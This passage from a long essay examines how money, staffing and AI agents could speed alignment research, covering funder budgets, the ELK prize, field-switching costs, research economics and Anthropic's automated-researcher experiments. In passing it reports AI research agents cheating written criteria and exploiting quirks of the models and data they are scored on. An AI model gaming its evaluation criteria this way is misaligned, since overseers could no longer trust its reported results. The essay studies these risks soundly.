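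Leike proposes two precautions in *Alignment is not solved*. The first is to repeat the most interesting findings many times. This would expose lucky results, but not a flaw shared by every repetition. The second is to write down criteria for good research, let the agents work towards them, and revise the criteria whenever the agents find a way to cheat. This works as long as somebody notices the cheating. In the example, if revising the criteria made misleading proposals ten times rarer, the reviewer could choose from 1,000 proposals and still pick a sound one 90 per cent of the time.

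## What can money buy?

A funder who can't reliably tell good proposals from bad could try to compensate by funding more proposals. Philanthropists can now afford this, because the money available for AI safety is growing much faster than the number of people working on it.

### How much money there is

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the EA Forum, lists what philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The figures cover all of AI safety, and many are best guesses from public information. The last column below divides expected spending by the number of staff.

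| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Expected per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | 70 | $14m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 13 | $27m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2 | $125m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 8 | $13m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 8 | $4m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2 | $10m |
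| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | 2 | $10m |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m | 1 | $6m |

These funders gave about $540 million in 2025 and expect to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, though these totals count some money twice because funders also give through one another. The 2026 figures are less certain. Longview's comes from doubling the growth shown on its website for the first half of the year. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a guess based on $130 million in grants so far.

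If the forecasts are roughly right, philanthropic spending will more than triple in a year. The number of technical safety workers grew by only about a quarter a year between 2022 and 2025. Organisations can spend some of the extra money on computers, higher salaries and AI agents, but they can't triple their experienced staff that quickly.

The digest doesn't show how much of the money goes to technical alignment, but calls for proposals give a partial answer. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. Schmidt Sciences put $10 million into 27 research grants. An academic grant can be fairly small. Two Canadian professors received $412,500 over two years, according to University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded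 Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

Funders also support whole organisations, so funding calls understate the total. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), but part of that was for building the field.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Only part of this is public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities.

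The AI companies don't publish comparable totals for their own alignment teams. Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff in the 2025 headcount and has advertised alignment posts at $350,000 to $500,000, which gives a very rough estimate of $14 million to $20 million a year in salaries. Its total spending on the team is probably much higher, because this estimate leaves out computers and company shares, and the team has grown quickly.

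### Do funders run out of money or of good projects?

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals suggests that money wasn't the funder's main limit. It offered to spend substantially more than $40 million if the applications were good enough, which it would have had no reason to do if it expected to turn away excellent proposals for lack of money.

The Alignment Project had over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. That is about one in 13 applicants, but about six in ten of those shortlisted. These figures don't show whether the rejected proposals were poor or the budget was too small. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* put the first round's awards at over £27 million, all the money announced in February, and said that AISI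 was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. So this programme may well have run out of money while it still had projects to fund.

Funders also need people to assess proposals. Coefficient Giving made 226 public grants in 2025, worth about $1.8 million each on average. To spend $1 billion in 2026 with its present staff, it would have to place about $14 million per person, two and a half times as much as in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has two people to place an expected $250 million. The easiest way for so few people to spend so much is to make very large grants to organisations they already trust. That would speed up existing lines of research but do little for someone who wants to start a new one.

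Much less money goes to small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. It pays out about $3 million a year, less than it once did, and may be slow because it is reorganising. Manifund made 234 grants from its $6 million in 2025, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, expects to give $4 million in 2026. Together, these three funders account for less than 1 per cent of the money expected this year. Larger funders may support newcomers too, but a person with an untested idea could easily struggle to find a year's salary while an established laboratory has more money than it can spend on good candidates.

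Coefficient Giving supplied about three quarters of the 2025 total, and most of that money came from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz. If its staff undervalue some kind of research, the other funders can replace only a small part of the missing money.

Some people in the field complain that funders hold money back because they can't judge proposals. One forum commenter, dismayed that Open Philanthropy might be doing this, said it should fund the proposals anyway. They argued that even people doing bad research would think about what better research might look like, and that more donations would come once the wider public became alarmed. They also suggested paying people to study all the hard parts of the problem, since it is much easier to check whether somebody is learning a curriculum than whether their research is good.

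Another forum user, more favourable to the funders, said that they have few proposals they expect to do more good than harm, and that some of the good ones don't look good to an outsider. A grant can do harm if the person it trains goes on to make AI systems more capable, and each new member adds to the work of keeping a field together. The reply was that medicine, however inefficient, progresses faster with more people, and that alignment should have a million researchers and more than $100 billion a year.

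Medicine can progress despite a great deal of poor work because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help. Conceptual alignment research is the part of the field least like medicine because it has no such tests. Paying people to learn partly avoids the problem of judging research without tests, though a funder would still have to trust whoever wrote the curriculum.

### A prize for new ideas

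A funder who offers a prize pays only after seeing the work. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, offered prizes for ways to elicit latent knowledge (ELK), the problem that Wentworth's Alice gave up on. ARC wanted a way to train models to report what they know rather than what a human observer would believe.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* explained that ELK was unsolved in the worst case. For every training method ARC had thought of, it could describe a situation in which the model would give clearly bad answers despite knowing the truth. Entrants proposed new methods, and ARC looked for situations that would defeat them. One participant in the forum discussion of the same title said they had sent in two rough ideas and been told that existing counterexamples seemed to cover both. The judges therefore had a clear way to reject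 proposals, which few other problems in conceptual alignment offer.

ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that by mid-January ARC had received 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, it had received 197 proposals. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, and the prize money averaged roughly $1,400 per proposal received.

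Paying more people to think about ELK mostly produced approaches the organisers had already considered. The 197 entries included some tricks and counterexamples that were new to them, but a forum moderator who praised the contest a year later didn't know of any entry that ARC had found both new and very promising.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. He entered it and spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 if he had been eligible. He thought he had come to understand the problem well, but he didn't regard his proposals as substantive progress on alignment.

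His experience suggests that a prize is a cheap way to make capable people learn a problem in detail. It also shows that a winning entry could be far from a solution. Prizes suit people who can afford to work for a few weeks without knowing whether they'll be paid. Someone who needs two years to develop an idea would still need a salary.

### Would famous scientists do better?

A funder might instead recruit people who have shown exceptional ability in other fields. Yudkowsky argued against this in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that funders can't expect great alignment work just from paying celebrated geniuses $5 million each.

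He reasoned that such people become celebrated in fields where anyone can quickly see which results are good, and that they may not do as well without that feedback. They also chose fields where their talent would be easy to recognise, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. He expected that they wouldn't know where the real difficulties of alignment lie or be able to tell good work from bad. The funders couldn't tell either, unless he evaluated everything himself, which he lacked the stamina to do.

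He conceded that very able people have a better chance than someone picked at random, especially if they are in their twenties, are truly interested and have done the reading. He had slightly more hope for a promise to pay large sums for good work after it was done, with separate advance payments to people who might produce it later.

The first part of the argument fits Kahneman and Klein's view that expert intuition needs practice with feedback. But the mathematical tools Wentworth hopes physicists will bring still work when feedback is slow.

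The claim about judgement is harder to answer, but it also counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion, because somebody has to decide which work deserves the large payment afterwards. ARC could decide because it had a supply of counterexamples, but its prizes still went mostly to ideas that didn't solve the problem.

Others doubt that the offer would attract the people it was meant for. In the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's list, someone who had repeatedly asked about hiring people as strong as the mathematician Terence Tao reported that all the advisers said such people can't be paid to work on problems that don't interest them. The advisers said attempts with university professors had already shown this. So a funder may do better to look for eminent people who are already interested.

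### The Alignment Project's outsiders

The Alignment Project is an attempt to do that. AISI believes that progress needs many disciplines, and its 60 projects come from fields such as mathematics, economics, learning theory and cognitive science. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, far below Yudkowsky's $5 million. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI first judged the applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team. It then helped shortlisted applicants explain how their work would reduce the danger and plan it in detail, before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals.

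Grantees can also discuss their ideas with an AISI researcher throughout the project. This partly answers the objection that outsiders won't know where the difficulties are, as long as the adviser knows. But advising grantees takes up the time of people who could otherwise mentor junior researchers.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. They will study, for example, what a system should remember and forget, which people who design rules for humans cannot choose. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Developers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will reach. With Silverstein and Ganguli's, the solutions follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer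 training away from misaligned ones.

AISI announced these grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. The selection does show that eminent scientists will apply without multimillion-dollar offers. But each of these teams proposed to use tools its members already had. That may be exactly what alignment needs from them, or the grants may be funding their usual work, relabeled as alignment research.

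### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measures how much money it takes to move scientists away from their usual work. It uses data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Applicants can usually propose whatever they like, but the NIH also issues targeted calls that set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

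Myers compared the words in each scientist's earlier abstracts with the stated aims of each call to measure how similar they were. He then looked at who applied. The more extra grant money it takes to get scientists to apply to calls far from their earlier work, the harder it must be for them to change topic.

There is a complication, because a larger grant also attracts more rivals, which makes it less appealing. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, explains how he dealt with this. He first estimated how likely each scientist was to apply, and added up these chances to get the number of competitors that any one scientist would expect. He then estimated:

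Chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × money on offer + δ × expected rivals

Here σ measures how strongly similarity attracts applicants, and φ measures how strongly money does. Dividing σ by φ gives the extra money that would make up for a given loss of similarity. Ignoring the rivals would make scientists seem much less interested in money than they are.

Even with this correction, money had a weak effect. The elasticity was about 0.1, so 10 per cent more expected funding would shift a scientist's topic by about 1 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early version of the study, in which a change of one standard deviation required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a 30 per cent change would cost roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides.

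A 30 per cent change is smaller than it sounds. ACSH, an American science organisation, gives the example of a vaccine researcher who moves to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary from the journal's publisher, AEA, reports that being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of similarity.

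Myers also measured the grants' effects by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. In 2019 he reported that both effects faded after four to five years, but in his 2024 slides he reported that the changes in research direction persist, so it is unclear how long a funder's influence lasts.

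The $4 million is a research grant, not a payment for changing one's mind, so the funder gets research for it. The published paper found that targeted calls may be worth their extra cost, because the scientists who pursue them are more productive.

### How far the result applies to alignment

Biomedical scientists have laboratories, trained staff and a good chance of other NIH money for the work they already do. A mathematician who turns to alignment has less equipment to give up, and a recent graduate has hardly any, so getting them to change topic may cost much less than Myers's figures imply. But moving from economics or physics to alignment is a far bigger step than moving from one virus to another.

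His estimate also describes typical scientists, whereas an alignment funder needs only the most willing. The Alignment Project attracted over 800 applications with grants of at most £1 million. The pattern of who applies does carry over to alignment, however. If closeness to past work matters more than money, a call for alignment research will mainly attract people who can present their existing work as alignment, and a larger grant wouldn't do much to change that. A funder who wants work on a neglected problem would have to describe it precisely and reject good proposals on other subjects.

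People persuaded to change fields won't necessarily do well in the new one. Hill, Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of researchers' new work falls steeply as they move further from their previous work. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a similar penalty among people applying to doctoral programmes outside their field. They were less likely to get in, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate. They were also no more likely than others to produce exceptional work.

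Both findings support Yudkowsky's doubts about outsiders, though neither is about alignment. Newcomers to established fields compete with specialists, but until recently alignment had almost none. Citations also reflect what a field already values. If Wentworth is right that alignment researchers value the wrong things, a physicist who worked on the right ones might get few citations.

In the doctoral study, a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. Established scientists similarly told Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* that the two keys to a successful switch are a mentor in the new field and money to make the change.

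Myers knew of no grant that paid scientists simply to change the focus of their laboratories, since funders nearly always expect new results for their money. An alignment funder could offer one that pays a salary for a year or two of study alongside an experienced researcher, with no obligation to publish. Fellowships such as MATS already pay people early in their careers to study with experienced researchers, but they last only months, and fellows are expected to finish with a research project.

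## Does research go faster when more people join it?

Funders who bring more people into alignment want faster progress, but twice as many researchers seldom make progress twice as fast. Some of them will repeat work that others are already doing, for instance. Economists who study research allow for this with a simple formula:

Progress per year = c × L^λ

Here L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well the work spreads over more people. If λ is 1, twice the people make twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, progress grows with the square root of the number of people, so four times the people make twice the progress.

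| λ | Progress with twice the researchers | Progress with ten times the researchers | Researchers needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.58 | 32 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 4 times as many |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 5.62 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 times as many |

A funder considering a single grant needs to know how much one more researcher would add. According to the formula, that person adds λ times as much as the average researcher, so at λ = 0.5 a newcomer as able as everyone else adds half as much. Progress still has no ceiling as more researchers join, whereas the earlier two-input model had one when labour was a poor substitute for direction.

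The formula goes back to Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Many models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted them. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write his alternative as:

Growth rate of technology = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the current level of technology and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances, because earlier researchers have already made the easier discoveries. λ reflects how people working at the same time get in each other's way.

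### How large is λ?

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates that a 1% increase in research effort raises the rate of progress by about 0.1% to 0.85%. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many studies and found an average of around 0.2%, which would mean that doubling the rate of progress takes 32 times the researchers. They also found some evidence of publication bias, and the estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour.

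Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, used a different method and got a higher figure for λ, about 0.5, which they regarded as a plausible lower bound. In their model, λ equals the return on research spending multiplied by research's share of output, divided by productivity growth. They used cautious values for the return (30 per cent), the share (2.2 per cent) and growth (1.25 per cent a year). They doubted an earlier estimate of 0.2 because it relied on patents, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century.

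*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which forecasts how far AI could speed up technology, assumes a value of 0.75. It takes this assumption from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). That paper's estimate of β for the whole economy assumes that λ is 1.

The estimates differ so much partly because it's hard to know which researchers to count. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where progress is easy to measure as the fall in computing power needed to play at a given strength. But the researchers responsible could be the few people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Erdil and colleagues report that the data often can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the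 number of researchers makes no difference. That is hard to believe, so the data are probably too poor to measure λ.

Alignment has the same problem in an extreme form, and nobody has a usable λ for the field. Safety papers rose more than fifteenfold while the technical headcount doubled, which would imply a λ of about 4, with each doubling of staff multiplying progress by nearly 16. But people outside that headcount wrote most of the papers, and paper counts don't measure progress. The economists' work gives good reason to expect a value below 1, but a funder can't tell from it whether the next hundred researchers would add most of what the last hundred did or very little.

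### Duplicated work and time spent coordinating

Jones and Williams call the loss from duplication "stepping on toes". The duplication can be accidental, as when two people separately discover the same improvement to inkjet printers, or deliberate, as when companies race for a patent. Alignment researchers rarely race for patents, but they can easily duplicate one another's work by accident, especially if AI companies keep their results private. This may be common, since most of the 197 entries to ARC's prize contest proposed approaches the organisers had already considered.

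Suppose there are 100 equally good projects and each researcher picks one without knowing what the others have chosen. On average, 50 researchers will cover about 40 of the projects, 100 will cover 63 and 200 will cover 87. Going from 100 to 200 researchers adds about as many projects as going from 50 to 100, but takes twice as many extra people. A public list of who is working on what would prevent most of this duplication, but someone has to maintain it and every researcher has to read it.

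Larger teams also need more coordination. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. The newcomers need training from the people who are already behind schedule, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 10 pairs among five people to 190 among 20.

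If each member of a team spent 2 per cent of their time keeping up with each colleague, a team of ten would do the work of 8.2 people, a team of 25 the work of 13, and a team of 40 the work of only 8.8. The economists' formula can't represent this decline, because in it progress always rises with L. Organisations reduce the loss by dividing into small groups that seldom need to consult each other. Alignment researchers can do this when a problem can be split into parts, which is easier for a set of experiments with an agreed score than for a new theory.

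### Steps that have to wait

Some research steps have to happen in order, even if researchers never duplicate work and need no meetings. They can't interpret an experiment before it has run, or find out whether a safeguard still works on the next generation of models until a company has trained one. Some connectors need years of argument with experienced researchers before they produce much, and hiring more people doesn't shorten that time.

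Imagine a research programme with two years of steps that must follow one another, plus work that would take the present staff three more years but that any number of people could share. With n times the staff, the programme takes:

Years needed = 2 + 3/n

The work takes five years with the present staff, 3.5 with twice the staff, and 2.3 with ten times the staff. No number of researchers can finish it in less than two years.

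Suppose the results have to be ready before a dangerous AI system arrives. If that is two and a half years away, the field needs six times its current staff. If governments or companies delay the system by a year, twice the current staff is enough. If the system is only 18 months away, no amount of hiring is enough, but a one-year delay would make success possible with six times the staff. An extra year helps more, compared with extra people, the closer the deadline is to the two-year minimum.

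Even without such steps, working longer adds more progress than increasing staff by the same proportion. If ideas don't get harder to find and λ = 0.5, a field that works for twice as long makes twice the progress, while one that doubles its staff makes only 1.41 times as much. A field would need four times the people to double its progress by hiring alone.

This is the best argument for slowing AI development to help alignment research. With more time, junior researchers could become leads, other groups could repeat important findings, and researchers could study one generation of models properly before the next replaced it. Larger projects could also build on earlier work. Some of the pessimists already describe the shortage as one of time. Bourgon thinks alignment may take several generations of research, and Wentworth thinks interpretability might succeed if it had about ten times as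 long as it seems to have.

How much a delay would help depends on what slows down. Leike plans to adapt safeguards from each model to the next, so a complete halt to training would also postpone the tests his team learns from, as well as better AI assistants for researchers. If companies stopped large training runs but kept looking for better methods, they might catch up quickly once the halt ended. A company that slowed down alone would gain little if a competitor built the dangerous system on the original date. If Wentworth is right about the choice of problems, much of the field would spend the extra years on the wrong ones, though researchers would also have more time to notice the mistake.

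### Harder ideas and crowded fields

The best-known evidence that research takes growing effort comes from Bloom and colleagues, who divided the rate of progress in various industries, products and firms by the number of researchers behind it. In their leading example, maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

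The share of this fall due to harder ideas depends on λ. If λ is 1, the problems have become 18 times harder. If λ is 0.5, 18 times the researchers provide only about 4.2 times the effective effort, so the problems have become about 4.2 times harder and crowding accounts for the rest. The figure for chips doesn't distinguish between the two effects. The choice of cases may also matter, because Bloom and colleagues could study only those where they could match researchers to results. They dropped the falling price of light, for example, because it depended on inventions as different as electric generators and LEDs.

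Chip research had a clear measure of success for half a century, and alignment has no similar measure. Progress may still get harder in parts of alignment, as it did with chips. In 2025, simple fixes at Anthropic removed most of the harmful behaviour its tests could detect, and whatever remains is probably harder to find and fix.

New ideas may also be harder to recognise in a crowded field. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They compared each subject's list of its 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order stays the same. They also measured how often a new paper was disruptive, meaning roughly that later papers cited it without citing the older work it built on.

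| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's top 50 and the next | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Typical time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | less than 1 year |

In large fields, the leading papers tend to keep their position, and the few new papers that join them do so almost at once. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, so authors learn to present their work as extending those papers. For example, as electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the top 1 per cent of papers rose from 8.6 to 16.7 per cent, and the bottom half's share fell from 43.7 to just over 20 per cent.

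Citations measure attention rather than progress, and an old field may keep citing the same papers because they are right. In their *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans consider that small new fields may try many ideas until they settle on a fruitful set, which then attracts more people. In that case, a field's age would explain both its growth and why it keeps citing the same papers. They found that size still had an effect after they accounted for time, but they could not rule out other causes.

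Alignment is still a small field by this measure. The main machine-learning conferences now accept roughly 1,000 safety papers a year, near the lower end of the table, though preprints and blog posts would raise the total. So crowding probably hasn't yet made new alignment ideas hard for specialists to notice. But many safety papers now come from the wider machine-learning field, which is more than ten times as large. In a field that publishes 10,000 papers a year, Chu and Evans expect only 27 per cent to be disruptive.

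### Why a small field may be different

Most estimates of λ come from whole economies or long-established industries, where researchers have already taken up many of the good projects. In the earlier example, 200 people choosing among 100 projects achieved only 37 per cent more than 100 people did, which corresponds to a λ of 0.45. With 1,000 good projects to choose from, they would achieve about 90 per cent more, which corresponds to a λ of 0.93. Researchers who choose projects in the same way can therefore have a low λ in a mature field and a high one in a new field. People who think alignment still has many easy gains left have a good reason to set the lower estimates aside.

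Teams can also test rival approaches at the same time, which saves calendar time because no team has to wait for another. Suppose five independent approaches each take two years to test and each has a 20 per cent chance of working. One team would need ten years to test them all. Five teams could do it in two years, with a 67 per cent chance that at least one approach works. That is 3.4 times one team's chance over the same two years, about what the formula gives for five times the people at λ = 0.75.

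Both arguments depend on newcomers spreading out across different projects, because a thousand good projects don't help much if everybody chooses from the same 50. Newcomers will spread out less if they all train with the same mentors and apply to the same funders. AI agents working in parallel have also tended to converge on the same ideas.

A low λ doesn't mean that a field has too many researchers. In a typical case of Jones and Williams's model with λ at 0.5, the best level of research spending for society was about 1.7 times what the market would choose. The two roughly matched only when λ fell to about 0.25. The market spent too little mainly because inventors capture only part of the benefit of their inventions, which outweighed the effect of duplication. This probably applies even more strongly to alignment, since most of the people who would benefit from safe AI will never pay for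 alignment research. But the comparison assumes that research produces something of value, which critics such as Wentworth dispute.

### What happened when programmers sped up

Since 2025, software companies have in effect tested what happens when one stage of a project gets much more labour and the later stages don't. Programming is a useful comparison because much alignment research is writing and running code.

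*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the main program. Developers made an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

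AI was responsible for only part of that. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Some of their other methods gave smaller effects, and developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size is uncertain. The company provided AI without spending limits, and He et al. think its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

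Reviewing became the difficulty, because the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses many kinds of defect.

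*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how AI tools affect later stages of software development. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and compares each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows its estimates for developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

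| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but finished releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that human effort, which makes the two very poor substitutes. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no rise in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

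A release may contain more than it used to, so a count of releases could understate the gain. Demirer and colleagues had only indirect evidence on quality and left out software that companies write for their own use. They also warn that their figures may not apply outside programming. The pattern probably does carry over, because an alignment project also passes from code to experiments, then to interpretation and a decision about what to do next. Leike's team may be an exception if decisions take as little of its time as he says.

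*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) examines the same problem in science theoretically. In its model, technology makes research ever easier to produce, but reviewers still need time to establish whether it is sound. They can establish more in an extra hour when the research is better, so careful researchers also save reviewers' time.

The company that He and colleagues studied kept increasing its output by letting people review less of it. The company could tolerate this because developers can test software, see it fail and reverse a bad change. An alignment team could also review less of its code, but reviewing less of how it interprets results would be much riskier, because a wrong interpretation might go unnoticed until a company had relied on it to release a more capable system.

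## What happened when AI agents were given alignment problems?

AI coding tools speed up one stage of research. In 2026, several groups gave AI agents whole research projects. Anthropic did this twice with alignment problems, and calls its agents automated alignment researchers. These agents mainly had to do one of the three tasks that make up direction, choosing an approach.

### A weak model teaching a stronger one

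Wen and colleagues published the first experiment in April 2026. It imitated a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model represented the human supervisor, and a model about eight times as large represented the smarter system. The task was to pick the better of two chat replies. The small model's answers were often wrong, and the AI agents looked for ways to train the larger model on these answers without teaching it the same mistakes.

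The measure of success was performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best attainable accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best attainable accuracy is the student's accuracy when it learns from correct answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student could reach 80 per cent. A training method that brings the student to 64.6 per cent has a PGR of 0.23, because it closes 4.6 points of the 20-point gap. A method that brings it to 79.4 per cent has a PGR of 0.97.

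In the experiment, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, for a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached a PGR of 0.97.

The comparison favored the agents. The researchers only adapted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the researchers' code. The agents could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. Picking the best of many scores on the same test favors lucky results, so tests on other data are more informative than the 0.97 score.

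Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on different tasks, checking mathematical answers and computer code. Anthropic reports that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human score. The other method achieved 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied on the larger model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

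They also tried a method in Anthropic's normal training system, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. The result improved by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* concluded that the results had vanished in production. But they tried only once, and probably not with the best method. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78.

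That method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong by comparing its answers with the student's initial preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct any errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the preferences was too crude, because they had the student choose between A and B without letting it reason first. They also accept another explanation, that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

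No independent group appears to have published a replication, although Anthropic has released the code and data.

### Nine starting points

Before the main run, Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague suggestion. One was to use tools for examining the inside of a model, and another was to change how much weight the training gave to different examples. A second team of nine, which got no suggestions, improved more slowly and finished with a PGR of a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score.

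The team without suggestions had become less varied in its ideas. Wen and colleagues measured this by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, then calculating the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices, which rises as the agents spread out across families. For nine agents, the entropy is 0 bits if all work on one family, about 1.4 bits if six work on one family and the other three each work on a different one, and 3.2 bits if all nine work on different families.

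Without suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Economists describe the same duplication among human researchers. A few vague sentences of suggestions largely prevented it, and the agents kept working on a wider range of methods. But each condition had only one team, so luck may account for some of the difference in scores.

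More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. In earlier trial runs, agents did much worse when they worked from a large pool of specific ideas that the researchers had Claude write in advance. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and the pool itself contained many self-training ideas. A fixed sequence of steps also held the agents back. Without one, they ran small experiments to check an idea before committing to it. Wen and colleagues did not test these lessons at full scale.

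Agents narrow their search outside alignment too. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes four leading agents that each had 12 hours to improve machine-learning models for 25 scientific tasks. They mostly used the same general engineering techniques and rarely tried anything specific to the problem.

Wen and colleagues ask whether the April result means that research needs taste or only diversity. The agents succeeded in some directions that the researchers had expected to fail. In one, the student scored 0.75 after training only on the half of the examples where the teacher's answers best matched the student's own way of grouping similar cases. A research lead who trusted their own taste might have ruled out such a project. The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and checking those methods took them far less time than devising them would have.

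### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The second experiment tried a wider range of problems and recruited more people for comparison. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour that already have public tests, including deception, power seeking, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). They describe the work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the April experiment, so this was not an independent check of it.

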